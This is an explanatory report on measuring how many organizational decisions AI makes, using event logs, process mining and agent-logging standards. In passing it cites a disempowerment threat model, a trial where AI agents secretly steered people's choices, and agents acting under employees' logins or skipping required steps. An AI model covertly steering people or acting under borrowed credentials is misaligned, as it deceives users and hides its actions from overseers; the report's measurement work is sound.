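# Using Decision Logs and Process Mining to Estimate the Share of Organizational Decisions Made by AI

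## What it means to measure AI's share of an organization's decisions

AI's share of an organization's decisions is the number of decisions made by AI divided by the total number the organization makes, for a stated period and stated kinds of decision. Insurers, banks, retailers and public agencies decide very large numbers of individual cases, such as whether to pay a claim, grant a loan, refund a purchase or stop a benefit. People decide some of these cases, and software decides others by applying fixed rules or running an AI model. The computer systems used for this work record much of it, so in principle someone could count the decisions. In practice, people who want to know AI's share have mostly used surveys and ratings, and some have proposed no method.

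Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. They say companies and governments have served human interests reasonably well partly because they could not run without human labor and thought. Firms that let AI make the choices it can make faster and more cheaply will outcompete firms that reserve those choices for people, so each firm has a reason to delegate a little more. The usual statistics might miss this shift, since output could keep growing while people had less and less say in where the money went. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for new economic measures, including two about decisions: the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, and the scale of AI spending that nobody supervises.

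They give no procedure for either measure and don't specify which decisions are major, how much AI involvement makes a decision primarily AI's, or what records an investigator would use. They also list as an open research question how to tell AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, objects that many proposed measures count AI use without separating the uses that empower people from the uses that disempower them. It adds that people whose AI writes all their code may have lost nothing important. The same objection applies to any measure of AI's share of decisions. If an insurer's software settles every small claim as the managers intended, AI's share is high but the managers are still in control. Because the share only measures who settles cases, conclusions about lost influence require other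 evidence, such as the interviews the post suggests.

### Surveys and ratings

*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a framework for scoring companies on their use of AI, includes a question about the share of recurring decisions that AI handles. Its five answers range from all decisions being made by humans to more than 55% being fully automated, with humans reviewing only exceptions. Each answer combines a percentage range with a form of oversight. In the 10–30% answer, a person must approve AI recommendations, and in the 30–55% answer, a person can override automated decisions. None of the five fits a company where AI recommends the outcome in 70% of cases and staff approve every one. Respondents also have to know or guess the share before they can answer.

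Questions about individual decisions are easier to answer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes surveying researchers at AI companies about high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run or deploying a model. For each decision, respondents would mark whether AI generated the options, supplied analysis, drafted the memo, or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. A company could attach the questions to the sign-off it already requires. Chan and colleagues rate the survey's feasibility as only low to moderate, because the company would first need to define which decisions to track and how to assess AI's involvement in them. They add that researchers may have reputational reasons to understate AI's role.

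AI developers have begun to report how much of their own work AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that its model Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 groups at several levels of detail. Claude then researched how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned each task a level of automation.

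The levels come from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal by the research group Epoch AI. They run from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works from end to end with little or no human involvement. "Leads" is level 4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective".

AI's share of work can also be a poor guide to its share of decisions. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) distinguish between delegating execution, review and decision-making to AI agents. They find that delegation of decision-making is the least advanced, since people at these companies still set the higher-level directions and make the consequential go/no-go decisions. They also warn that an average can conceal a line of research in which AI leads every task.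 Anthropic's 26% could therefore be well above AI's share of the company's important decisions and well below its share in a particular line of research.

### Events, cases and decisions

Surveys and ratings rest on somebody's judgment, after the fact, of how a decision came about. Software writes an event log while the work is going on. An event log is a time-ordered record in which each entry gives what happened, when, in which case and usually under which account. A case is one run of a process, such as one insurance claim from receipt to payment. Process mining is a set of methods that reconstruct how a process actually ran from its event log; companies mostly use it to find delays and breaches of procedure. Here is an invented log with two cases:

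| Case | Time | Activity | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | 3 March, 09:02 | Receive claim | web-portal |
| 1041 | 3 March, 09:02 | Estimate repair cost | svc-estimate |
| 1041 | 3 March, 09:03 | Approve payment | svc-claims |
| 1042 | 3 March, 09:10 | Receive claim | web-portal |
| 1042 | 3 March, 14:37 | Refuse claim | kmeyer |

Each line in an event log records one event. *Process Mining Handbook* (van der Aalst and Carmona, 2022) describes an event as typically having a case identifier, an activity name and a timestamp, with optional attributes such as cost, location or "resource", the field's word for whoever or whatever did the step. Because the resource is optional, a log can be good enough for finding bottlenecks without recording who or what acted.

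A decision point is a place in a process where a case can go more than one way, and a decision settles which way it goes. The log above contains two decisions in this sense, the approval in case 1041 and the refusal in case 1042. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025), a legal paper, uses "decision" more broadly to mean the output of a computational procedure, which would make the repair estimate a decision too.

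To compute AI's share, an investigator also needs to know what type of actor made each decision: a person, a fixed rule, a statistical model, an AI agent, or a mixture of these. The account column is only a clue. The name "svc-claims" suggests a software login, but the software might apply a short rule, run a large model, or upload decisions that a claims handler typed into a spreadsheet the day before. The name "kmeyer" suggests a person, but the log doesn't show whether Meyer read the file or approved a model's draft refusal without reading it.

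### Four levels of human involvement

Meyer's refusal could have come about in quite different ways, and a yes-or-no label for "human" would cover all of them. Four levels are enough for most purposes:

- No human involvement. Software receives the case, settles it and carries out the result.
- Formal approval. A person signs off, with no sign that they examined the case or could have changed the outcome.
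- Substantive review of a machine proposal. Software recommends an outcome, and a person who examines the case and has the power to change the result accepts or alters it.
- Decision by a person. Someone examines the case and chooses the outcome without a machine proposal, though perhaps with software that fetches documents or does arithmetic.

Review of a proposal and decision by a person both involve substantive human input, meaning that a person examined the case and could have changed its outcome. Epoch AI's scale does not distinguish substantive input from other involvement. A person who "approves outputs" at its level 4 might study each one or approve them all without examining them, which is another reason that Anthropic's figure does not convert into a share of decisions.

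A machine can steer the result even when a person substantively reviews its proposal. Pistillo and colleagues warn that formal human authorization may not guarantee a human decision, and they cite a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option their AI agent was secretly assigned to favor. Some of those people may well have read and considered the options, and all of them could have chosen differently. The four levels would class the choices of those who did consider the options as substantive review. The levels are based on what the person did and had the power to do, so measuring how far the machine's proposal swayed them would require a separate experiment.

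### Automated decisions and AI decisions

Suppose that in 1995 an insurer programmed its computer to pay any windscreen claim under $300 from a customer with a current policy. Payments made under this rule leave no human event in the log, and neither do payments approved by a language model that reads the claim form. Both kinds of decision are automated, meaning that no person had any input into the particular case. Only the language model's approvals are AI decisions, because a learned model rather than a fixed rule set the outcome.

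Writers on the subject often treat automated decisions and AI decisions as the same thing, sometimes on purpose. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) uses "AI decision" without specifying whether machine learning is involved, and acknowledges that this sacrifices precision for readability. That is reasonable in a discussion of discrimination, where a crude rule can do as much harm as a neural network, but it would make a measurement of AI's share misleading. An insurer that replaced its old rules with models over five years could report the same share of automated decisions every year, even as the portion made by AI rose from none to nearly all of them.

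Many real systems combine a model with fixed rules. A model might score each claim for fraud, and a rule might then send every claim scoring above 0.7 to an investigator and pay the rest. One workable test is whether a different score would have changed how the claim was handled. If so, the model helped determine the outcome, but someone still has to state whether such claims count as AI decisions or belong in a separate category. A person also chose the 0.7 threshold, and that one choice helped decide many later claims, so counting only cases would leave it out.

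### The share as a formula

Once an investigator has a list of decisions and a judgment about each, the arithmetic is short. Number the decisions i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let a(i) be 1 if decision i had no substantive human input and 0 if it had some, and let w(i) be the weight of decision i. Then, adding up over every decision in the stated set,

automated share = Σ w(i)a(i) ÷ Σ w(i)

If every decision has weight 1, the automated share is the number of automated decisions divided by the total number of decisions. The AI share has the same denominator, but its numerator includes only automated decisions in which a learned model set the outcome, so it can never exceed the automated share.

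A hypothetical insurer makes 1,000,000 claim decisions a year. Its log labels 800,000 of them "system" and attaches a person's user ID to the other 200,000. If we accept these labels and weight every decision equally, the automated share is 80%. The AI share could be anywhere from 0 to 80%, because the "system" label covers both a rule written in 1995 and a language model. The 80% figure also depends on what counts as one decision, what counts as human input, and how we weight the decisions.

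The 1,000,000 decisions are final decisions to pay or refuse a claim. Before each one, the insurer's software might check that the policy is in force, that it covers the damage, and that the claim is not a duplicate. Each check could have changed the outcome of the claim. Counting the checks adds 3,000,000 automated decisions and, without any change in the business, raises the share to 3,800,000 out of 4,000,000, or 95%.

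Counts from one AI project show how much AI's measured share can depend on what is counted. *Atria Dawn* (2026) reports on a team that built an AI model with constant help from AI agents, and separates who proposed an option from who chose it. In 567 decisions about methods and parameters, AI proposed 64.6% of the chosen options but made the final choice in only 9.2% of cases, while people made it in 85.5%. The participants made these attributions themselves, so they may overstate the human role somewhat. The agents' logs also allow counting in a much finer unit, the single action. By early September 2026, the median participant's agents were taking 28.5 actions for each human prompt. Counting each action and each prompt as one decision would put the human share at about 3%. Most of those actions were probably too trivial to count as decisions, but the formula doesn't exclude them, so the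 person doing the count has to.

The insurer's figure also depends on what counts as human input. Suppose that in half of the 200,000 decisions with a user ID, the employee approved a machine's proposal without opening the file. Under the definition of a(i) above, those 100,000 decisions count as automated and the share rises to 90%. If every logged sign-off counts as human input, the share stays at 80%. Corrections can also lower the figure. If 50,000 of the "system" entries turn out to be uploads of decisions staff had made elsewhere, the automated share falls by five percentage points.

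If the 200,000 claims that carry a user ID are also the largest, weighting claims by dollar value would pull the automated share well below 80%. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, propose a more elaborate measure. They multiply the rate at which a person or system makes decisions by the decisions' average impact, the number of places they take effect, and the fraction that take effect without substantive reversal from outside. Their model is purely theoretical, and a claims log would supply the rate and perhaps the dollar amounts, but little of the rest.

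Kulveit and colleagues also choose weights, though implicitly. Their first measure counts only "major" decisions, which gives those a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. Their measure of unsupervised AI spending weights decisions by money and has no denominator, so it is an amount and not a share. The insurer's payouts without human review might total hundreds of millions of dollars a year, all of which would count as unsupervised spending. But hardly any single claim is a major corporate decision, so the same million decisions would add almost nothing to the fraction of major decisions. That fraction would depend on choices about prices, reinsurance and acquisitions, which never pass through the claims system.

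## Reconstructing decisions from event logs

The hypothetical insurer's million decisions were already listed and labeled, but a real insurer's software writes to separate tables for claims, payments and letters, and an analyst has to build the list from those. The analyst collects the events, links each one to a case, works out the process that the cases followed, and finds the points where cases took different paths. Each pass through such a point counts as one decision, and the total depends on choices the analyst makes at every step.

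### From tables to cases

Event data is scattered across many database tables and, as van der Aalst and Carmona note, may be incomplete, duplicated or inconsistent, for example because someone swapped the day and month when typing a date. Once the events are in one table, the analyst picks a case identifier, the column whose values group events into cases. Fahland (2022), in *Extracting and Pre-Processing Event Logs*, stresses that the data do not determine this choice. In his sample table of 32 events from a shop, the order, delivery, user and customer columns could each serve as the identifier.

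Using the order number as the case identifier groups all 32 events in the table into five cases. Using the delivery number leaves out 21 of them, because they have no delivery number. One of the lost events is an employee, Charles, aborting the packing of order 56, which was quite possibly a decision. For measuring AI's share of decisions, the safest identifier is usually the thing being decided on, such as the claim, the loan application or the order.

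Software can also miss a decision because of a mistyped case number. *Decision Discovery in Business Processes*, by de Leoni and Mannhardt, includes a sample loan log in which the event that skips the credit assessment has the case number HX66, while the events before and after it have HX65. This is probably a misprint, but the software would assign the event to a separate case and find no assessment decision in HX65.

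### Discovering the process

Process discovery means working out from recorded cases which activities can follow which. The simplest result is a directly-follows graph. To make one, the analyst draws an arrow from one activity to another if the second ever comes immediately after the first in a case, and labels the arrow with how often this happens. Most commercial tools still rely on these graphs.

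Van der Aalst, in *Foundations of Process Discovery*, builds one from a log of 16 cases whose activities are called a, b, c, d and e. Here are his cases with insurance activities in place of the letters:

| Sequence of activities | Cases |
|---|---|
| Register, check policy, estimate damage, close | 10 |
| Register, estimate damage, check policy, close | 5 |
| Register, refer to fraud team, close | 1 |

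Counting each pair of neighboring activities gives the arrows of the graph:

| From | To check policy | To estimate damage | To refer to fraud team | To close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Check policy | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Estimate damage | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Refer to fraud team | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The log contains 16 decisions, one per case, because the only choice is whether to handle a claim in the ordinary way or refer it to the fraud team. Every ordinary claim gets both a policy check and a damage estimate, and their order makes no difference to the claim. Three activities have more than one arrow leading out of them, and an analyst who treated every such fork as a decision would count 46: 16 after registration, 15 after the policy check and 15 after the damage estimate.

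The graph is wrong here because it cannot show that two activities both happen, in either order. It also allows histories that never occurred, such as a claim that closes after the policy check with no damage estimate. More advanced discovery methods treat two activities as parallel if each sometimes comes directly before the other, as with the policy check and the damage estimate. They treat two activities as alternatives if both follow registration but never follow each other, as with the policy check and the fraud referral. Many of these methods produce a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between circles as activities take place. If a circle has arrows to two activities, only one of them can use the token, so the circle marks a decision point.

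A case can pass the same decision point more than once. In another of van der Aalst's examples, 160 cases go through two checks, and after each round a case either repeats the checks or closes. Cases repeat the checks 80 times in total, so the 160 cases contain 240 decisions.

Analysts often hide rare paths to make a model readable, which is risky when the aim is to count decisions. If an analyst drops every sequence that occurs fewer than five times from the 16-case log, the fraud referral disappears, and the other 15 claims seem to involve no decision at all. In a company where software handles routine cases and people handle unusual ones, this filtering would tend to remove human decisions first. De Leoni and Mannhardt describe a method that keeps a rare path if the case data explain it, but for a count it is safer to return to the unfiltered log once the main structure is clear.

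### Finding the rule behind a split

Decision mining looks for a rule that predicts which path a case took at a decision point. *Decision Mining in Business Processes* (Rozinat and van der Aalst, 2006) demonstrates it on an insurer's liability claims. After registration, a claim gets either a full check or a quicker check of the policy alone. A person or system then evaluates the claim, and the insurer pays or rejects it.

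Rozinat and van der Aalst study the choice of check by turning each past claim into one row of a table. The columns hold what the log recorded before the split: the amount, the customer and the type of policy. The table excludes data recorded after the split, which could not have influenced the choice. The last column gives the check the claim received. A decision-tree algorithm then searches for the tests on the earlier columns that best predict the last one. It finds that claims over 500 on a "normal" policy get the full check and all others get the quick one.

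The same example shows that a model can have more splits than decisions. It has three decision points, but most people would see two decisions: which check to do and whether to pay. The extra one arises because approval starts two parallel activities, one of which is the payment, and the model has a separate split for each. Both splits depend on the status, "approved" or "rejected", already recorded in the evaluation step. An analyst should count the evaluation once and use that step to identify who or what made the decision, because the payment event might list the account of a payment system that only carried out an employee's approval.

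Some decisions don't change the path a case takes. In de Leoni and Mannhardt's loan process, the bank sets the interest within a band that depends on the size of the loan. The figure it chooses matters a good deal to the customer but doesn't change which activities follow. To include such decisions, an analyst has to look for events that write a value to an important field, as well as for splits in the process.

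Later methods relax some of the 2006 approach's assumptions, including that exactly one branch is open to any given case. De Leoni and Mannhardt describe an extension for splits where two branches may both be reasonable. It trains a decision tree, then trains further trees on the cases the first one gets wrong, so the resulting rules can overlap. Researchers applied it to cases of suspected sepsis at a Dutch hospital and found overlapping rules at some decision points and exclusive ones at others. At some splits, such as whether a loan applicant renegotiates, the recorded data may not predict the branch at all.

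### What a good fit shows

An exact decision rule recovered from an event log does not show that software made the decisions. *Foundations of Process Enhancement* (De Leoni, 2022) gives a sample log of five loan applications, with a person's name attached to every recorded step. A decision tree correctly sorts all five into those that the bank rejected and those that went on to approval. Under the tree's rules, applicants over 70 are always rejected, and so are those aged 61 to 70 who want a loan for more than ten years. The five cases are invented, so they are not evidence about real banks, but the tree would look the same whether loan officers followed an age limit by custom or software enforced it and the officers just sent the letters.

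A rule that predicts the branch describes a regularity in the outcomes, which a program or a consistent clerk could have produced. A learned model could also have produced it, even if the rule is simple, because a model may behave like a simple threshold on most of the cases it processes.

A poor fit is just as ambiguous. De Leoni and Mannhardt point out that staff may act on circumstances that the system doesn't record, which makes their choices look inconsistent in the recorded data. An AI model's choices would look inconsistent too if it decided claims by reading photographs and letters, but the decision tree had only the amount and the policy type.

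Decision mining is more useful for choosing what to investigate. If 9,960 of 10,000 large claims got the full check that the rule predicts, a person may well have intervened in the other 40. An analyst can pull those 40 files and ask the people involved what happened. A sudden change in the rule at a known date is also worth investigating, though it could equally reflect new software or a new instruction to staff.

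### Trying to recognize people by their behavior

In *Human decision point mining in semi-automated workflows*, a master's thesis at the Open University of the Netherlands, Houwer (2020) tried to identify the human decision points in a process automatically. The idea came from bot detection in online games, where some players use bots to collect rewards for them. Researchers had detected these bots by grouping players by style of play and training a classifier for each group. Houwer reasoned that a similar analysis of behavior in a company's log might identify the steps performed by people.

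The test data were six months of IT support tickets from 2019. After removing tickets with no recorded beginning or end, Houwer had 11,746 complete cases with 45,131 events. Houwer planned to discover the process, find its decision points and the rules behind them, build a model of typical human behavior, and compare the decision points with that model to see which looked human.

Process discovery produced a plausible model of how tickets moved from "new" to "closed", but the other steps did not work. Rozinat and van der Aalst's decision-mining software displayed the decision points but could not learn any rules, because the log had only eight attributes, mostly ticket statuses and times, whereas the game researchers had about 50. Houwer found no published list of traits that mark human behavior in office workflows, and so made up a behavior model by hand with placeholder categories. The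 comparison step gave no results.

The failure is weak evidence about whether the idea could work on better data, but the thesis describes two obstacles that richer data might not remove. Staff following a workflow have much less freedom than players in a game, so their styles may be harder to tell apart, and typical human behavior may differ from one process to the next. The extracted log also had no column for who changed a ticket's status, so even if the classifier had produced an answer, Houwer could not have checked it against the log.

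Research on robotic process automation has taken a more direct approach, using logs kept by the software robots themselves. These robots click and type in ordinary applications as an employee would, so a business system can record their entries much as it records a person's. *Bot Log Mining* (Egger, ter Hofstede and colleagues, 2020) describes one program that translates the robot logs of three leading vendors into a standard format and another that merges them with the log of the business process. Egger and colleagues published a journal version in 2024.

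A merged log is much stronger evidence than a guess based on behavior because it includes the robot's own record of what it did and when. But it covers only robots whose logs the analyst can get, and a robot, like any other software account, may be entering decisions that people made elsewhere.

Companies can also record what employees click and type. These recordings might capture choices that never reach the business system as separate events, but they lack case identifiers and mix useful actions with stray ones. *Accurate and Noise-Tolerant Extraction of Routine Logs in Robotic Process Automation* (2025) proposes a way to separate the repeated routines in such a recording despite the noise, in order to find routines that robots could take over. An analyst using this technique to count decisions would still have to match each run of a routine to a claim or an order.

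### Copied, batched and duplicated events

Even with the right decision points, the number of events may not equal the number of decisions. A conventional event log assigns each event to exactly one case, but many real events concern several things at once. Suppose a purchasing manager approves one order for ten items, and software approves 90 orders for one item each. If each order is a case, the log has 91 approvals and the human share is 1.1%. If each item is a case, the analyst has to copy the manager's approval into ten cases, so the log has 100 approvals and the human share is 10%.

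Object-centric logs record an event once instead of copying it for each object involved. In *No AI Without PI!*, van der Aalst argues that forcing such events into a single kind of case misrepresents the process, and recommends data in which one event can refer to many objects of different types. A manager's approval of an order with ten items is then a single event linked to the order and its items. An analyst can examine the process by order or by item and still count the approval once.

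One event can also represent many decisions. The same manager might select 40 orders and approve them all with one click, which the system records as one event. The manager could have refused any of them, so counting by order gives 40 decisions, while counting by event gives one. If software approved another 960 orders individually that week, the human share is 4% by orders and about 0.1% by events. An object-centric log links the manager's one event to all 40 orders, so the analyst can calculate both figures but must still choose which to use.

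Sometimes several events record the same decision. Systems often log the start and completion of an activity separately. Fahland's table has three rows for the packing of order 72, because one employee started it, another suspended it and the first resumed it two days later. Different systems may also use different names for the same activity. If a claims system writes "Approve claim" and the accounting system writes "Claim approved", a merged log has two approvals for every real one. If some cases are missing one of the two entries, the model may also treat the names as alternative branches and show a decision point that doesn't exist. *A Multi-View Framework to Detect Redundant Activity Labels* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to look for such pairs automatically by comparing the meaning of the labels, the data attached to the events and the activities that come before and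 after.

The reverse happens when two different activities share one name. A "Send letter" event may belong to the approval branch or the refusal branch, so it can't show which way the case went. Rozinat and van der Aalst's method follows each branch forward to an event that identifies it. If the branches merge before such an event, the method leaves the unidentifiable branch out of the analysis. This is sensible when the goal is a reliable decision rule, but it makes a count of all decisions too low.

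Loops also need care, because a repeated event may not record a new decision. If a claim can go back for re-evaluation, each new evaluation is usually a new decision about whether to pay. But if the decision was which of two departments should handle a case, and the chosen department then repeats its work several times, only the first of those events reflects that decision.

### Decisions that leave no event

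A decision to skip a step may leave no event in the log. In De Leoni and Mannhardt's example, a loan application that fails verification goes straight to the final decision, and no entry marks the skipped assessment. Software can often infer the skipped step by comparing the case with a model of the process, and then add it to the case's list of steps.

Decisions made by phone, by email or in a meeting are harder to recover. If a regional manager agrees over the phone to pay a disputed claim, the log may show only the clerk's later entry, so the decision is counted but attributed to the clerk. If the manager decides to leave the claim for another month, there may be no entry at all. People probably make far more of these unrecorded decisions than software does, since software already works inside the systems that produce the logs. The automated share in a log is therefore likely to be too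 high. Estimating by how much requires evidence from outside the log, such as asking staff about a sample of the cases they handled.

The gaps are also systematic. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Event Logs to Governed Action*, describe event logs as partial traces that depend on how a company configured its software, what it rewards and how employees get around the rules. They add that the same event label can mean routine progress in one organization and a breach of the rules in another. Two insurers with identical processes could therefore show different automated shares if only one makes its staff log phone calls.

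### Process mining with AI agents

Research from 2025 and 2026 on AI agents in process mining focuses much more on helping agents act than on counting their decisions. Yang and colleagues review several lines of this work. Some researchers use language models to answer managers' questions about a process. One such system, PMAx, calculates results with ordinary software on the company's side and uses the language model only to interpret them, to reduce the risk of invented figures. Others study agents that run parts of a process within explicit constraints and explain their choices. A third group studies when to intervene in a running case, and tests its methods in simulators because a real log never shows what would have happened under the other option.

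Yang and colleagues argue that a standard is still needed for when the evidence in a log justifies an action. They propose that an agent's recommendation include its predicted consequences, the strength of the evidence, the conditions under which the agent has authority to act, and an audit trail back to the calculations. The agent could also defer, ask for approval or refuse, and a benchmark would recognize that any of these responses can be correct.

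The proposal is a research agenda rather than a working system, but the records it describes would make decisions much easier to count. An AI agent that considers a refund and refers the case to an employee has made a choice, but an ordinary log may record only the employee's later approval. The proposed log would also record the referral, the reason for it and the employee's authority to approve the refund. An analyst could then count the referral and the refund as two decisions by different actors, or count only the refund, and state which method they used.

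Reconstructions also go out of date sooner when agents are involved. Yang and colleagues warn that once agents recommend changes to a process, staff and business partners adapt, so the next log records a process that behaves differently. A company that mapped its decision points in January and gave agents a larger role in March would have to map them again before comparing the two periods.

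## Recording whether a person or a machine acted

A list of decisions gives the denominator of the automated share, but to calculate the numerator, an analyst has to know who or what made each decision. Houwer's ticket log had no column for this. Most logs do have one, which usually holds an account name. However, neither of the two main event log formats requires a company to record whether the actor was a person or a machine. Newer formats for AI agents identify the agent in detail but contain little about the people who direct it or approve its actions.

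### The actor in XES and OCEL 2.0

Berti, Koren and colleagues (2023), in *OCEL (Object-Centric Event Log) 2.0 Specification*, describe XES, short for eXtensible Event Stream, as the first comprehensive standard for storing event data. The engineering association IEEE adopted it in 2016 and published a revision in 2023. XES has three optional fields for the actor. The org:resource field holds the name or identifier of whoever or whatever triggered the event, org:role holds that resource's role, and org:group holds its department or team. Without the XML tags, the approval in case 1041 might look like this:

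```
concept:name      Approve payment
time:timestamp    2026-03-03T09:03:00
org:resource      svc-claims
org:role          claims approver
org:group         motor claims
```

An XES resource may be a person or a device, and none of the three fields shows which. The role isn't a reliable guide, because a company that hands an employee's work to software may give the software the same role. XES is extensible, so a company can add its own field for the actor type. But another company may choose a different field name or categories, and an analyst comparing their logs would have to translate between them.

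OCEL 2.0 is a standard for object-centric logs. Every event must have a type and a time, but the formal definition has no element for the actor. Berti and colleagues list workers among their examples of objects, alongside products, machines and orders. A company that wants to record who refused claim 1042 can therefore create an object for Meyer and link it to the refusal. Each link carries a qualifier, a label for the part the object played. In the specification's own example, qualifiers separate the organizer of a meeting from the other participants. The refusal could have three links:

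| Event | Qualifier | Object | Object type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse claim, 3 March, 14:37 | claim decided | 1042 | Claim |
| Refuse claim, 3 March, 14:37 | proposed by | draft-model | AI model |
| Refuse claim, 3 March, 14:37 | decided by | kmeyer | Employee |

This record separates the model's proposal from Meyer's decision, which a single resource field can't do. An object's attributes can also change over time, so the company could record that svc-claims ran a fixed rule until June and a language model afterwards. But the definition doesn't require any of this. The company could instead store "kmeyer" as a plain attribute of the event, give employees and programs the same object type, or leave actors out of the log entirely.

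### Two proposals for logging agents

Shen and colleagues (2024) proposed Agent System Event Data, or ASED, which extends XES by making the agent a separate entity instead of a name attached to an event. The entity holds the roles the agent plays and the organizations it belongs to. In outline, case 1041 would then have two linked records:

```
agent    A7     role: claims approver     organization: motor claims
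event    Approve payment     case: 1041     agent: A7
```

Vu, Körner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Behavior Mining* that process-mining software needs new or adapted algorithms to use ASED's extra data, because ASED changes the underlying structure of XES. ASED also has no place for details specific to generative AI, such as a model's written reasoning or the cost of running it.

Vu and colleagues, who work at the business software company SAP, keep the XES structure and add new types of event. A "prompt" event records what the user typed. Other events record the start and finish of an agent's task, each call to a language model, each use of a tool, and each handover from one agent to another. Their sample record comes from a simulated coffee shop, where a customer asks for an espresso for someone called Max:

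| Event | Time | Details recorded |
|---|---|---|
| prompt | 09:28:38.479 | The customer's message |
| agent_start | 09:28:38.482 | Order Agent |
| call_llm | 09:28:38.483 | Model gpt-4.1; 372 tokens in, 27 out; 691 milliseconds |
| execute_tool | 09:28:39.178 | Tool "process_order", with the order and the customer's name; 3.7 seconds |

An analyst reading this log could be certain that an AI agent placed the order. The prompt is harder to interpret because it comes from a person, but a customer's request is not a decision by the shop. The same simulated shop has an agent that rules on refunds. If a customer sent that agent ten messages and no employee took part, the refund would still be an automated decision. An analyst who counted every case with a human message as having human input would get an automated share of zero.

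The format has no event type for an employee approving or rejecting an agent's proposal, and Vu and colleagues leave combining human tasks with agent decisions to future work. The format also treats each call to a model as one indivisible event. If a model decides within a single call to refuse a refund and offer a voucher instead, the log has one event for two choices.

To test the format, Vu and colleagues recruited 18 practitioners, including consultants, enterprise architects and process managers. They spent an hour using four agents, which handled orders, stock, drinks and customer service. This produced 371 cases, some with failures the researchers deliberately caused. The participants then explored the results in a process-mining dashboard and completed a survey.

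The logs showed that the agents did not always do what they should have. The order agent sometimes skipped calculating the total. For similar orders, the barista agent estimated the preparation time before making the drink in 13 cases and skipped the estimate in four. In the survey, 83% of participants reported a moderate to extreme improvement in transparency, and 72% rated the insights helpful or very helpful.

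The test is good evidence that existing process-mining methods can work on agent logs in this format. It provides very little evidence about how often agents skip steps in real companies, since the cases came from a workshop with one scenario and one model. The survey figures are also shaky, because 83% is only 15 of 18 people. Even for a random sample of that size, the result would be compatible with anything from about 60% to 94% of practitioners, and the researchers instead selected participants to cover a range of roles. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceived usefulness, not whether the dashboards led anyone to a correct conclusion. They also didn't ask participants to work out which decisions involved a person, which would have been a more direct test for this report.

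### Agent traces under OpenTelemetry

Many companies already have detailed records of their agents in another form. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for software to report its own activity, mainly so that developers can find faults and delays. A trace follows one request through a system, and each operation within it is a span. The project's conventions for generative AI give standard names to the details that a span may contain. For an invented claims agent, two linked spans might include:

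```
Span 1
gen_ai.operation.name    invoke_agent
gen_ai.agent.id          agent-5512
gen_ai.agent.name        Claims Agent
gen_ai.agent.version     2026-02-14

Span 2, inside span 1
gen_ai.operation.name    execute_tool
gen_ai.tool.name         approve_payment
gen_ai.tool.call.id      call-80317
```

These spans are much more informative than "svc-claims". They identify the agent, its version and the tool it used, but not anyone who approved the payment or authorized the agent. The April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has no attribute for either, and neither does the longer attribute list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* as of November 2026. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, a company newsletter, argues that the conventions suit a developer who wants to know which software ran. An auditor would also want to know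 who authorized the agent, under what constraints, and whether it stayed within them.

The conventions are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by August 21. The November list directs readers to that repository, where newer drafts may include attributes that the list lacks.

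In the meantime, a trace may include a human approval without labeling it as one. Suppose a claims handler types "yes, pay it" in reply to an agent. The approval is then part of the message history, which the conventions make optional and flag as likely to contain sensitive information. If the company doesn't store messages, its trace will show the agent using the payment tool but not the handler's reply, so a payment that a person approved will look automated.

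Some software for running agents records approvals in its own way. According to Wang, writing for the vendor TrueFoundry, the company's TrueForge product has a specific event for approvals. An analyst should look for such vendor-specific records before concluding that nobody approved a decision.

Kubernetes is a widely used system for running software across many machines. Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 Observability*, a proposal for Kubernetes, would pass along two identifiers with an agent's requests, one for the agent and one for the user who delegated authority to it. It would also add attributes that OpenTelemetry lacks for recording the outcome of permission checks. A passed check shows that the agent was allowed to act, but not that a person looked at the case.

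Traces are also a poor basis for counting decisions, because companies often keep only a sample of them to save storage. They are more useful for identifying who or what made a decision that the analyst has already found in the event log.

### Why the account name misleads

A service account is a login, such as "svc-claims", that software uses. Several programs often share one account, so the account name alone may not show whether a fixed rule or an AI agent made a decision.

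Agents can also act under an employee's name. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes two common ways this happens. People give an agent their password or other credentials, or they install it on their computer and let it run under their local account. The claims system will then record "kmeyer" whether Meyer or Meyer's agent refused the claim.

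Scheduled jobs can make human decisions look automated in the log. During the day, claims handlers might choose which claims to pay, and at two in the morning a program might post all the payments under the account "batch-pay".

Actions taken through shared logins are the hardest to attribute, since several people, or people and an agent, may use the same one. Access keys for software cause a similar problem. NIST notes that a long-lived key doesn't prove identity, because any person or program with a copy can use it, and that companies often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

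The errors push the estimate in different directions:

| What happened | Account in the log | Effect of trusting the account name |
|---|---|---|
| An agent refused a claim using Meyer's login | kmeyer | Automated share too low |
| Meyer chose to pay, and a nightly job posted the payment | batch-pay | Automated share too high |
| A fixed rule and an AI agent used one service account | svc-claims | Automated share correct, AI share unknown |
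| Staff and an agent shared a login | claims-desk | Both shares unknown |

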